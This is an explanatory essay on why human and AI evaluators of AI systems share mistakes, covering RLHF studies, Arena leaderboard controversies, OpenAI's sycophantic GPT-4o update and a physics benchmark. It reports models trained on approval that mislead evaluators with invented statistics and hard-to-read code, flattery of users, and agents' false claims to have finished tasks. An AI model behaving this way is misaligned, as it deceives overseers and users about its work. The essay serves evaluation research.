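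More evaluators would not have solved the problem. If all the wrong answers in the Chatbot Arena version were equally convincing and evaluators erred independently, a majority of three would have approved 45% of these answers before training and 79% after it. Because each evaluator approved more than half of the wrong answers after training, a larger panel would have approved even more of them.

Training an AI system on human approval makes its evaluators more likely to share mistakes, because it tends to remove only the errors that most people notice. A wrong answer that fools one person in ten earns little reward, but one that fools nine in ten earns almost as much as a correct answer.

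Suppose 80 of a system's 100 answers are good. Ten have an obvious flaw, which each evaluator misses 20% of the time, and ten have a hidden flaw, which each misses 90% of the time. Training removes eight of the obvious flaws and none of the hidden ones. The share of good answers rises from 80% to 88%, but the chance that three evaluators all approve a given bad answer rises from 37% to 61%.

In this illustration, the system improves and the evaluators are as careful as before. The result is worse if evaluators approve an output because of its hidden flaw. Wen and colleagues' trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, and one evaluator who was fooled cited the "statement and statistics" as the reason for agreeing. Some of the model's incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those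 tests.

### How much did ordinary training contribute?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) challenges the claim that ordinary training produced these effects. It found that the original study's code cut each story to a short opening passage, so the model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward models were not given the story. As a result, the model's answers and its reward could not depend much on the truth, but a persuasive argument could still score well.

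Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer base model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly while the reward rose. They conclude that the missing text entirely caused the original result.

Their control experiment makes this doubtful. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories helped the model learn the task, but something else they had changed was enough to stop the decline.

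Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The original team's code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique with the original team's reply, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

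In the reply, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it. The second argument has some merit, since people do judge answers without checking the source. But their paper described the training as standard and mentioned neither restriction. Their human results are still good evidence that one system's wrong answers can fool most of a group of evaluators, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a system.

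Later experiments found similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models made things up more often when they were rewarded only for how much they changed the beliefs of people or other recipients. Also rewarding the models for how they persuaded, and giving them explicit guidance on strategy, reduced the fabrication and made them more persuasive. Developers may therefore not have to give up effectiveness to discourage fabrication.

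### What nine AI judges have in common

Measuring shared mistakes requires many evaluators to judge the same items and an answer key to score them against. In Kohli's study of AI judges, nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each judged the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the most common verdict among 100 people who had labelled the pair.

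The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of evaluators. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted fewer than one such pair. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli's model of independent judges predicted.

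The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong verdict. The error rate on unanimous pairs was 9.1%. It would have been about 0.02% if the judges had made their errors independently.

Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 between models from the same company to 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, perhaps because they made the same mistakes in their reasoning.

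The formula also applies to people, but the figure of 0.391 may not. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. There are two reasons to think this estimate is too favourable to people.

Kohli drew ten labels at random from those recorded for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items, so the calculation leaves out anything that links particular people, such as training from the same employer. The answer key also comes from the same labellers. If most of them make the same mistake, it becomes the correct answer in the key, and an AI judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

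Wen and colleagues' programming data provide a rough estimate that avoids the second problem, because a large set of tests determined whether each program was correct. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If they had erred independently, the correlation between two evaluators would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The correlation that remains once the truth is fixed is

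(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

At a correlation of 0.51, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only about two independent ones. This calculation assumes that all the reported correlations describe similar programs. It also concerns a small group of students who had little time and wrote similar tests, so it would be a mistake to apply 0.51 to human panels in general. But it suggests that people can share mistakes as much as Kohli's AI judges did.

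### When adding evaluators doesn't help

Statisticians can try to allow for shared mistakes by including them in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to point the same way. Applied to votes, it makes the probability of a particular set of approvals proportional to

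exp(sum of hⱼ over everyone who approves + sum of wⱼₖ over every pair who both approve)

Here hⱼ sets how readily evaluator j approves, and wⱼₖ is positive if evaluators j and k tend to approve together. The model has one set of values for good answers and another for bad ones. The best rule is still a weighted vote if only the h values differ between the two sets, but if the w values also differ, whether evaluators agree is also evidence about the answer.

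Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when evaluators share mistakes, a rule that assumes independence can keep making mistakes however many evaluators there are, even if each is better than chance. This example has the same structure as their proof. Suppose half of all answers are good, and about 40% of a very large panel approves each bad answer. About 90% of the panel approves each of four in five good answers, but the remaining fifth have an unfamiliar format that puts evaluators off, and only about 10% approves each of those.

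Each evaluator approves 74% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, which is better than guessing. Under a rule that assumes evaluators judge independently, 10% approval counts as overwhelming evidence that an answer is bad. The rule therefore rejects one good answer in five, or 10% of all answers, and adding evaluators only increases the confidence it assigns to those rejections. Only good answers produce such one-sided votes, so a rule that models the dependence accepts answers with either 10% or 90% approval, and its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

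This works in the illustration because bad answers there never produce one-sided votes. If some bad answers also got 10% approval, no rule based on votes could tell them apart from the unfamiliar good ones. In practice, evaluators may approve a convincing false citation as often as a correct one. Modelling dependence among evaluators can help only if their shared mistakes produce a different pattern of votes from their shared correct judgements.

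Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the approach on ten AI judges. The table shows how often each rule gave the right label.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Best model of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

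These gains count against Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation cannot make up for correlated judges. On the sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and accuracy-weighted voting 72.2%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. But both methods ignore correlations between the judges' errors. A method that used these correlations did better than the majority on one dataset and worse on another. A pattern of votes can contain information that the effective number leaves out, because that number concerns only their average.

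Applying the approach to people would be harder. With ten evaluators, the full model has 111 unknowns, compared with 21 for Dawid–Skene. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the 111 unknowns from between 1,000 and 3,000 items that ten AI judges had all labelled, but few human panels have every member judge that many outputs. A smaller project can still follow their advice to check for correlations between evaluators that remain after allowing for uncertainty about the true labels.

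### When everyone agrees

Sometimes evaluators make the same mistake because the test is faulty. A display fault might hide the second half of every answer, or the evaluators might all receive the same wrong reference solution. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) showed that even a small chance of such a fault can make unanimous agreement less convincing as more people join it.

The main example in "Too good to be true: when overwhelming evidence fails to convince" is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. The assumed rates are that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of parades, something makes the suspect stand out, and each witness then picks that person 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three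 unanimous witnesses and falls as more witnesses agree.

The same arithmetic applies to people testing an AI system. As an illustration, suppose each evaluator approves 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, and there is a 2% chance that a flaw in the test makes everyone approve. For n unanimous approvals, the likelihood ratio is

(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Unanimous evaluators | Evidence that the system is good, if the test might be flawed | If the test cannot be flawed |
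|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 to 1 | 410 to 1 |
| 10 | 18 to 1 | 3.4 million to 1 |
| 20 | 7 to 1 | 12 trillion to 1 |

Even with only four evaluators, unanimous approval of a bad system is much more likely to come from a flawed test than from four separate mistakes. Further approvals point to a common cause, as in the earlier illustration of shared judgements, because twenty careful people would all approve even a good system only 12% of the time.

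A dissenting vote can therefore strengthen the case for the system. Suppose a flawed test makes each evaluator approve with 95% probability instead of certainty. Ten approvals then favor the system by about 30 to 1, while nine approvals and one rejection favor it by about 61 to 1. The odds rise because the rejection, though some evidence against the system, is stronger evidence that the test is working.

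This is no reason to ask fewer people, since the tenth evaluator might have given that rejection. The figures also depend heavily on the assumed chance that the test is flawed, which is usually a guess. If evaluators can still tell good systems from bad ones somewhat in a flawed test, adding more unanimous votes eventually strengthens the evidence again.

Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea. If all its judges voted to condemn a defendant in a capital case, the court acquitted. They argue that decision-makers should similarly suspect a fault when agreement exceeds a set limit. When evaluators of an AI system agree surprisingly often, it is better to inspect what they saw and repeat part of the test with different materials than to reject the system.

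### Getting evaluators to make different mistakes

Reducing the correlation between evaluators' errors can help far more than enlarging the panel. If the errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.391, the panel would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2. Doubling the panel to 18 with the original correlation would raise the figure only to 2.4.

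The most direct way to reduce shared mistakes is to give evaluators different information. One might run a program while another reads its code, or one might look up an answer's sources while another works out the answer without seeing the system's attempt. A majority vote is then a poor way to combine their verdicts, because two people who saw nothing wrong can overrule the one who found a false citation. The panel should instead investigate any specific fault that someone reports.

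Researchers can plant errors to test whether evaluators miss the same things. Suppose three evaluators each miss 30 of 100 planted errors. If their misses are independent, about three errors should go unnoticed by all of them. If all three miss the same 15, they share a blind spot, and the researchers know which errors to examine.

Errors planted to test evaluators must resemble the system's real ones. Hosking and colleagues included a check in which one answer responded to a different question, and raters gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time. This showed that they were paying attention, but similar raters missed most of the factual errors. Wen and colleagues found a comparable problem with an automated detector, which was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them but little better than chance on incorrect programs from their own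 model. Errors that earlier evaluators missed but a later check caught would make better tests than invented ones.

Evaluations can also score factual accuracy separately from style, but adding a question about facts to the form is not enough. Hosking and colleagues asked raters a separate question about factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters still missed most of the errors. Judging by the pay, a typical rater seems to have spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, which left little time to look anything up. Paying for accuracy may not be enough either. Wen and colleagues paid readers twice as much for a correct verdict, and the readers still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

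A more thorough approach would be to have one person list an answer's factual claims in plain language. A second person, who has not seen the original answer, could then check each claim against a source, while others judge how clear and useful the full answer is. A confident tone in the answer could not sway the checker, but the person who made the list might still leave out a claim that seemed too obvious to check.

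## What large numbers of user votes missed in April 2025

Websites and chatbot companies can collect judgments from thousands or even millions of users, far more than any expert panel could. In April 2025, favourable user judgments misled people about two AI models. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a high rating from a public voting site, but the site's users had judged a different version from the one Meta released. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users liked the new version. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people.

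### How votes become ratings

Meta's rating came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps people from voting based on a model's reputation.

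The site chooses which models meet, so a simple count of wins would favour models that faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each AI model a positive number π for its strength. The probability that A's answer beats B's is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

and a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

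Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B. Strengths of 16 and 9 fit these votes, because 16/(16 + 9) is 64%. If B also wins 60% of its votes against a third model, C, then C has a strength of 6. We can then predict that A would beat C in 16/(16 + 6), or 73%, of votes, even if users have never compared the two. Arena reports strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings. If π_A and π_B are the strengths of A and B, A's lead over B on this scale is 400 × log₁₀(π_A/π_B), or 100 points.

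That prediction assumes that a single number describes each model on every kind of task. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a case where that assumption fails. Among their four imaginary models, B beat D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. When they retired D before the second kind became common, the final ranking changed. Arena's real prompts shifted too, with Russian ones growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. By April 2025, the site had entirely or almost entirely stopped showing most of its older models.

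Ratings show only how models compare with one another. Doubling every strength would leave all the predictions the same, so a model could lead the table while giving mostly poor answers. The relative scale does have an advantage when people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that standards have risen, which would lower the average score of a model that hadn't changed but need not affect a comparison between two answers that the same person reads together.

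### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the model's performance for the price, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as the site was then called. That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

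People who tried the public model elsewhere soon reported that it performed differently. In response, Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The experimental version had written longer answers, with more formatting and many emojis. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

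Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since the announcement and the model's name on the site both included the word "experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta never said the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Willison reports that a few weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

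The fall from 2nd to 32nd may be less dramatic than it looks. The Decoder points out that the scores of neighbouring models often differed very little, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which summarises results from many benchmarks, also places the public version some way below the top, at 15th of the 101 models that Epoch tracked when the model was released.

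The voters knew which answers they liked, but it was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence about the public model, which they had never seen. Another million votes on the experimental version would have made its rating more precise without revealing anything more about the public one.

Arena voters also had no way to discover some weaknesses, such as trouble understanding very long texts. Singh and colleagues report that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. In a test of how well models understood long stories, the public Maverick scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder. Meta blamed uneven early results on faulty set-ups at the companies hosting the model, which may explain part of the gap.

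### Separating style from the rest

Arena had already been studying how much of a rating comes from presentation. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control", which adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. If β is the logarithm of a model's strength, the version with a term for length is

log-odds that A's answer wins = β_A − β_B + γ × z

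where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but very little when they have 500 and 520. A regression estimates γ and every model's β from the same votes. Li and colleagues also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

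Suppose model A's answers are usually twice as long as model B's. A wins 64% of the votes when its answer is twice as long, but only 50% when the two answers are equally long. Ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings would put A well ahead, by as much as 100 points if its answers were nearly always longer. Style control would rate the two models equally, because the regression attributes A's extra wins to length.

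When Li and colleagues applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. In April 2025, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth with style control on.

A regression can adjust only for features that somebody has measured. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added two features to the regression: the number of emojis in each answer and its tone, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick fell further, so the original style control had not removed all the benefit of its manner from the rating. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although that figure is not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers. Emojis had almost no effect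 once the regression included tone and length.

No list of features used for style control is ever complete. Flattery and invented evidence are much harder to count than headings, and the laboratory evidence showed that an assertive tone can make factual errors harder to notice. Style control treats a true answer and a false one identically if they have the same length, layout and tone.

The method can also overcorrect. A longer answer may have won because it explained its reasoning or covered a case that the shorter one left out. The regression would still attribute the win to length and lower the model's rating, even though the model deserved to win. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. For example, researchers could show some voters an answer and others a padded version with the same content, so that any difference in votes would come from the padding.

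Using a single γ also means assuming that length matters equally for every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently for answers from search tools, and it went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings on the search leaderboard while it studied the effect.

### Picking the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million Arena votes and found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

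A model chosen for having the highest of several scores was probably lucky. If each variant's measured score is its true strength plus random error, the highest score will on average be greater than any one variant's score, even when all the variants are identical. To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

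Arena objected that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is correct, and the margins imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But the argument of Singh and colleagues requires only this kind of chance variation. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

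The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for identical variants gives a similar figure, about 14 points. A model with an 11-point lead would win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and Arena said this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

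Real differences in how much people like the variants remain after new votes remove the effect of luck. If 27 variants have the same factual knowledge and differ mainly in tone and length, the one whose style voters prefer will win, and later votes will confirm its lead. Arena regards this as a benefit, since it argued that any large gain has to come from a better model. It is a benefit only to the extent that voters prefer what is better by the standard the reader cares about.

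Access to Arena's data may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The version with none won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 66.5% and 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge had decided those comparisons, so they don't show how many human votes the training would win. They do show that training on Arena's data can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts without improving its general knowledge.

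### How OpenAI released a flattering model

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI added these marks to the reward signals it used to train the April 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the other signals covered goals such as correctness and safety.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

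Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model while others keep the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though OpenAI says only that there were a small number of them.

The third kind of evidence came from experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody specifically reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while.

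OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts, but released it because users had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

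### How much should the doubts have counted?

We can judge OpenAI's decision fairly only by asking what each piece of evidence implied before anyone knew the outcome.

People tend to enjoy flattery, so users might respond well to, for example, 80% of harmless updates and 90% of harmfully flattering ones. At those rates, a favourable user trial multiplies the odds that the update is harmful by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which is very slight evidence that something is wrong. A trial with a hundred times as many users would measure more precisely how much people liked the update, but it wouldn't change what their approval implies about flattery.

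Now suppose there are five testers, who judge independently. Each has a 40% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmful update and a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless one. If two feel uneasy and three don't, the likelihood ratio is

(0.4² × 0.6³) / (0.1² × 0.9³) ≈ 4.7

If 5% of updates are harmful, the odds of harm start at 1 to 19. The user trial and the testers' reports together raise the probability of harm to about 22%. The update is still probably fine, but if further testing would reliably find any problem, waiting is worthwhile whenever a harmful release would do more than about four and a half times as much damage as the delay. A harmful release by OpenAI could easily have done that much damage, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

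The result depends heavily on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. If each tester feels uneasy about 30% of them instead of 10%, the same two doubts raise the probability of harm only to about 6%. People who know a product well may dislike almost any change to it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year and could have checked how often its testers had complained about those, but neither of its accounts gives that figure. Without it, we can't tell whether the company ignored a good warning or routine grumbling.

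The testers' doubts were also more informative than "slightly off" suggests. Some testers named tone and style, which the automated evaluations hardly covered and which users might be poor judges of. The two positive results therefore did not resolve this concern.

OpenAI could also have tested the testers' vague doubt instead of simply trusting or overruling them. It could have given the old and new models 100 foolish plans and counted how many each one praised. If the old model had praised 10 and the new one 40, OpenAI would have had a specific finding within a day or so. A few experts can suggest what to test even if their impressions are too unreliable to settle the question.

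### Why more votes don't remove a bias

Suppose n people each give a system a score. Each score is the true value plus a bias that the whole group shares and a random error of the person's own. If the random errors are independent, the average of the scores has

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

where the variance is that of one person's random error. Adding people shrinks only the second part.

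Suppose users overrate a flattering chatbot by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 25. The typical error of their average, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, is 10.3 points with 100 users and 10.0 with 100,000, so adding users beyond the first hundred barely improves the estimate.

Five experts whose random errors have a standard deviation of 15 might do better or worse, depending on the biases:

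| Users' bias | Experts' bias | Typical error of 100,000 users | Typical error of five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

In the first row, five experts beat 100,000 users. In the second, the users are less biased and beat the five experts, though eleven experts would beat them. In the third, the experts enjoy flattery as much as everyone else, so asking them adds random error and removes no bias. Experts who share training may also make correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the 7.0 in the first row becomes 10.1 and the experts lose their advantage.

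We can combine both groups' estimates in a weighted average. If we don't know the direction of either group's bias, and the two biases are unrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the expected squared errors. In the first row, the experts would get about two thirds of the weight and the users one third, and the typical error would fall to 5.7 points. If we know that users overrate flattering models, it is better to estimate that bias and subtract it.

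Arena's votes and OpenAI's trial compared models instead of scoring them one at a time, which often helps. If users overrate two models by the same 10 points, subtracting one average from the other cancels the bias. With 100,000 users for each model, the comparison would reliably detect a true difference of 3 points. But five experts would pick the better model only about 62% of the time, because their random errors are much larger than the difference.

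But the bias cancels only if it is the same for both models. Suppose the new version is 3 points worse than the old one, but users overrate the old one by 5 points and the new one, which flatters them, by 10. The new version then appears 2 points better, and a vote of 100,000 users will almost always favor it. The experts, if they are equally biased towards both versions, will still choose the old one 62% of the time.

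The bias in user votes changes when an update makes a model more flattering or when a company tunes a variant to win votes. User comparisons are therefore least reliable when developers have used the same users' approval to train or select one of the models.

### Preference as part of quality

Whether users are biased depends on what we want to measure. If we want to know which answers Arena's visitors prefer, their votes are unbiased by definition. Only sampling error remains, and 100,000 users will measure that preference more accurately than any five experts. Arena made this kind of argument in its reply to Singh and colleagues, writing that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", as The Decoder reports.

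Preference matters for many tasks. Someone who asks for a birthday poem or a friendlier version of an email is usually the best judge of the result. Users also know what they meant by a prompt, which an expert has to guess. Even the effects that style control removes are sometimes real improvements, since clear headings can help a reader find the right step in a set of instructions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's creators, reported that users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, although that was before the models and tactics of 2025.

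The argument is weaker when users can't tell whether an answer has the qualities they care about. A person may prefer a medical answer because it sounds reassuring, while also wanting it to be correct. If they later found out it was wrong, they would probably change their vote, even though it accurately recorded what they liked at the time.

OpenAI's diagnosis was similar. It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release. By then a much larger group was using the model for their normal tasks, and they could describe what bothered them instead of only clicking thumbs up or down. Users evidently could recognise the flattery in some circumstances, so the trial's failure is a reason to ask them different questions, and to ask again after they have used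 a model for a while, rather than to ignore them.

### What Arena and OpenAI changed

Arena now has rules to prevent the kind of confusion that arose over Llama 4. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A company may show a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Under these rules, Arena could not have listed the experimental Maverick unless the same version was publicly released.

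Arena still lets companies test several private variants and doesn't publish all the results. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Instead, Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but not with variants that a company chose for their style.

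Arena has continued to look for biases in the votes. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people voting in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression, as it had done for length. It can make these corrections because it records where each answer appeared and who made each model, but it has no record of whether an answer was true.

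In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for AI agents based on what happens during their work, such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. This avoids asking people for an opinion, but it can introduce other biases. One measure rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit and one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the measure in September. In October it added an index of failures that a satisfied user might never notice, such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

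In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let more volunteers try some models early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release. It also promised to act on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Outsiders will find that last promise hard to check, because they may never learn of a release that OpenAI cancels on its testers' advice. OpenAI could publish how often testers had doubts about a new model and how often those doubts proved justified. Those figures would also show how much weight to give testers' vague doubts in future.

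## When the AI system is right and its evaluators are wrong

Evaluators can check an AI system's calculations and proofs against an answer key, which seems easier than evaluating flattery or bedside manner. But people write the key and sometimes make mistakes. As AI systems improve, those mistakes account for a growing share of the disagreements between system and key.

### Fifty physics calculations

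*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the specialists adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by asking for the four-dimensional version of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. They could get the answer by modifying their existing work, but anyone else had to reconstruct the whole calculation.

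Physicists often state such results as formulas, which can have many equivalent forms. An AI judge might have been wrong about whether two formulas matched, so the researchers supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers that would be hard to guess. They then compared each number with the expert's.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 problems right in a single run. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

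Chandra and colleagues say only that there were "several" such cases. If there were between three and five, Astra scored 88% to 92% before the corrections and 98% after them. If there were four, the original key was wrong in four of its five disagreements with Astra.

Experts who recheck their work because a capable system disagrees with them might be too ready to accept its answer. Results from a second system lessen this concern. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without, and reached the accepted answer at least once on 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved. Two systems would rarely reach the same wrong number independently, though they might if both relied on the same flawed paper.

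Mistakes that Astra shared with the answer key would have gone unnoticed, because nobody had a reason to recheck answers that matched. Some experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Even Astra's one failure is debatable. The problem asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution used fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretch the usual meaning of "differential equation". The researchers concede that the problem might seem unfair. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, but none of the five systems they tested found one.

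### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose the key is wrong on a share k of the problems and the system is right on a share a. If their errors are independent, the key is wrong and the system right on k·a of the problems, while the key is right and the system wrong on (1 − k)(1 − a). Ignoring problems that both get wrong, the key is at fault in this share of disagreements:

k·a / (k·a + (1 − k)(1 − a))

The table shows the result for a key that is wrong on 4% of problems.

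| System's true accuracy | Disagreements in which the key is at fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 96% | 50% |
| 98% | 67% |

Once an AI system is more accurate than the answer key, the key is more likely than the system to be wrong when the two disagree. Evaluators who learned from weaker systems that the key is nearly always right will therefore misjudge a stronger one, even if the key hasn't changed.

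When the system and the answer key are both wrong on a problem with a numerical answer, their answers usually differ, so the problem also counts as a disagreement. Including these problems raises the share of disagreements in which the key is wrong from 4% to 8% in the first row, but only from 67% to 68% in the last.

Independence here means that the system is equally likely to be right whether the key is right or wrong. That may not hold, since a hard problem can mislead both the expert and the system. Suppose half of the 98% system's mistakes match mistakes in the key. The key is then at fault in 75% of the remaining disagreements, but a quarter of the key's errors never show up as disagreements.

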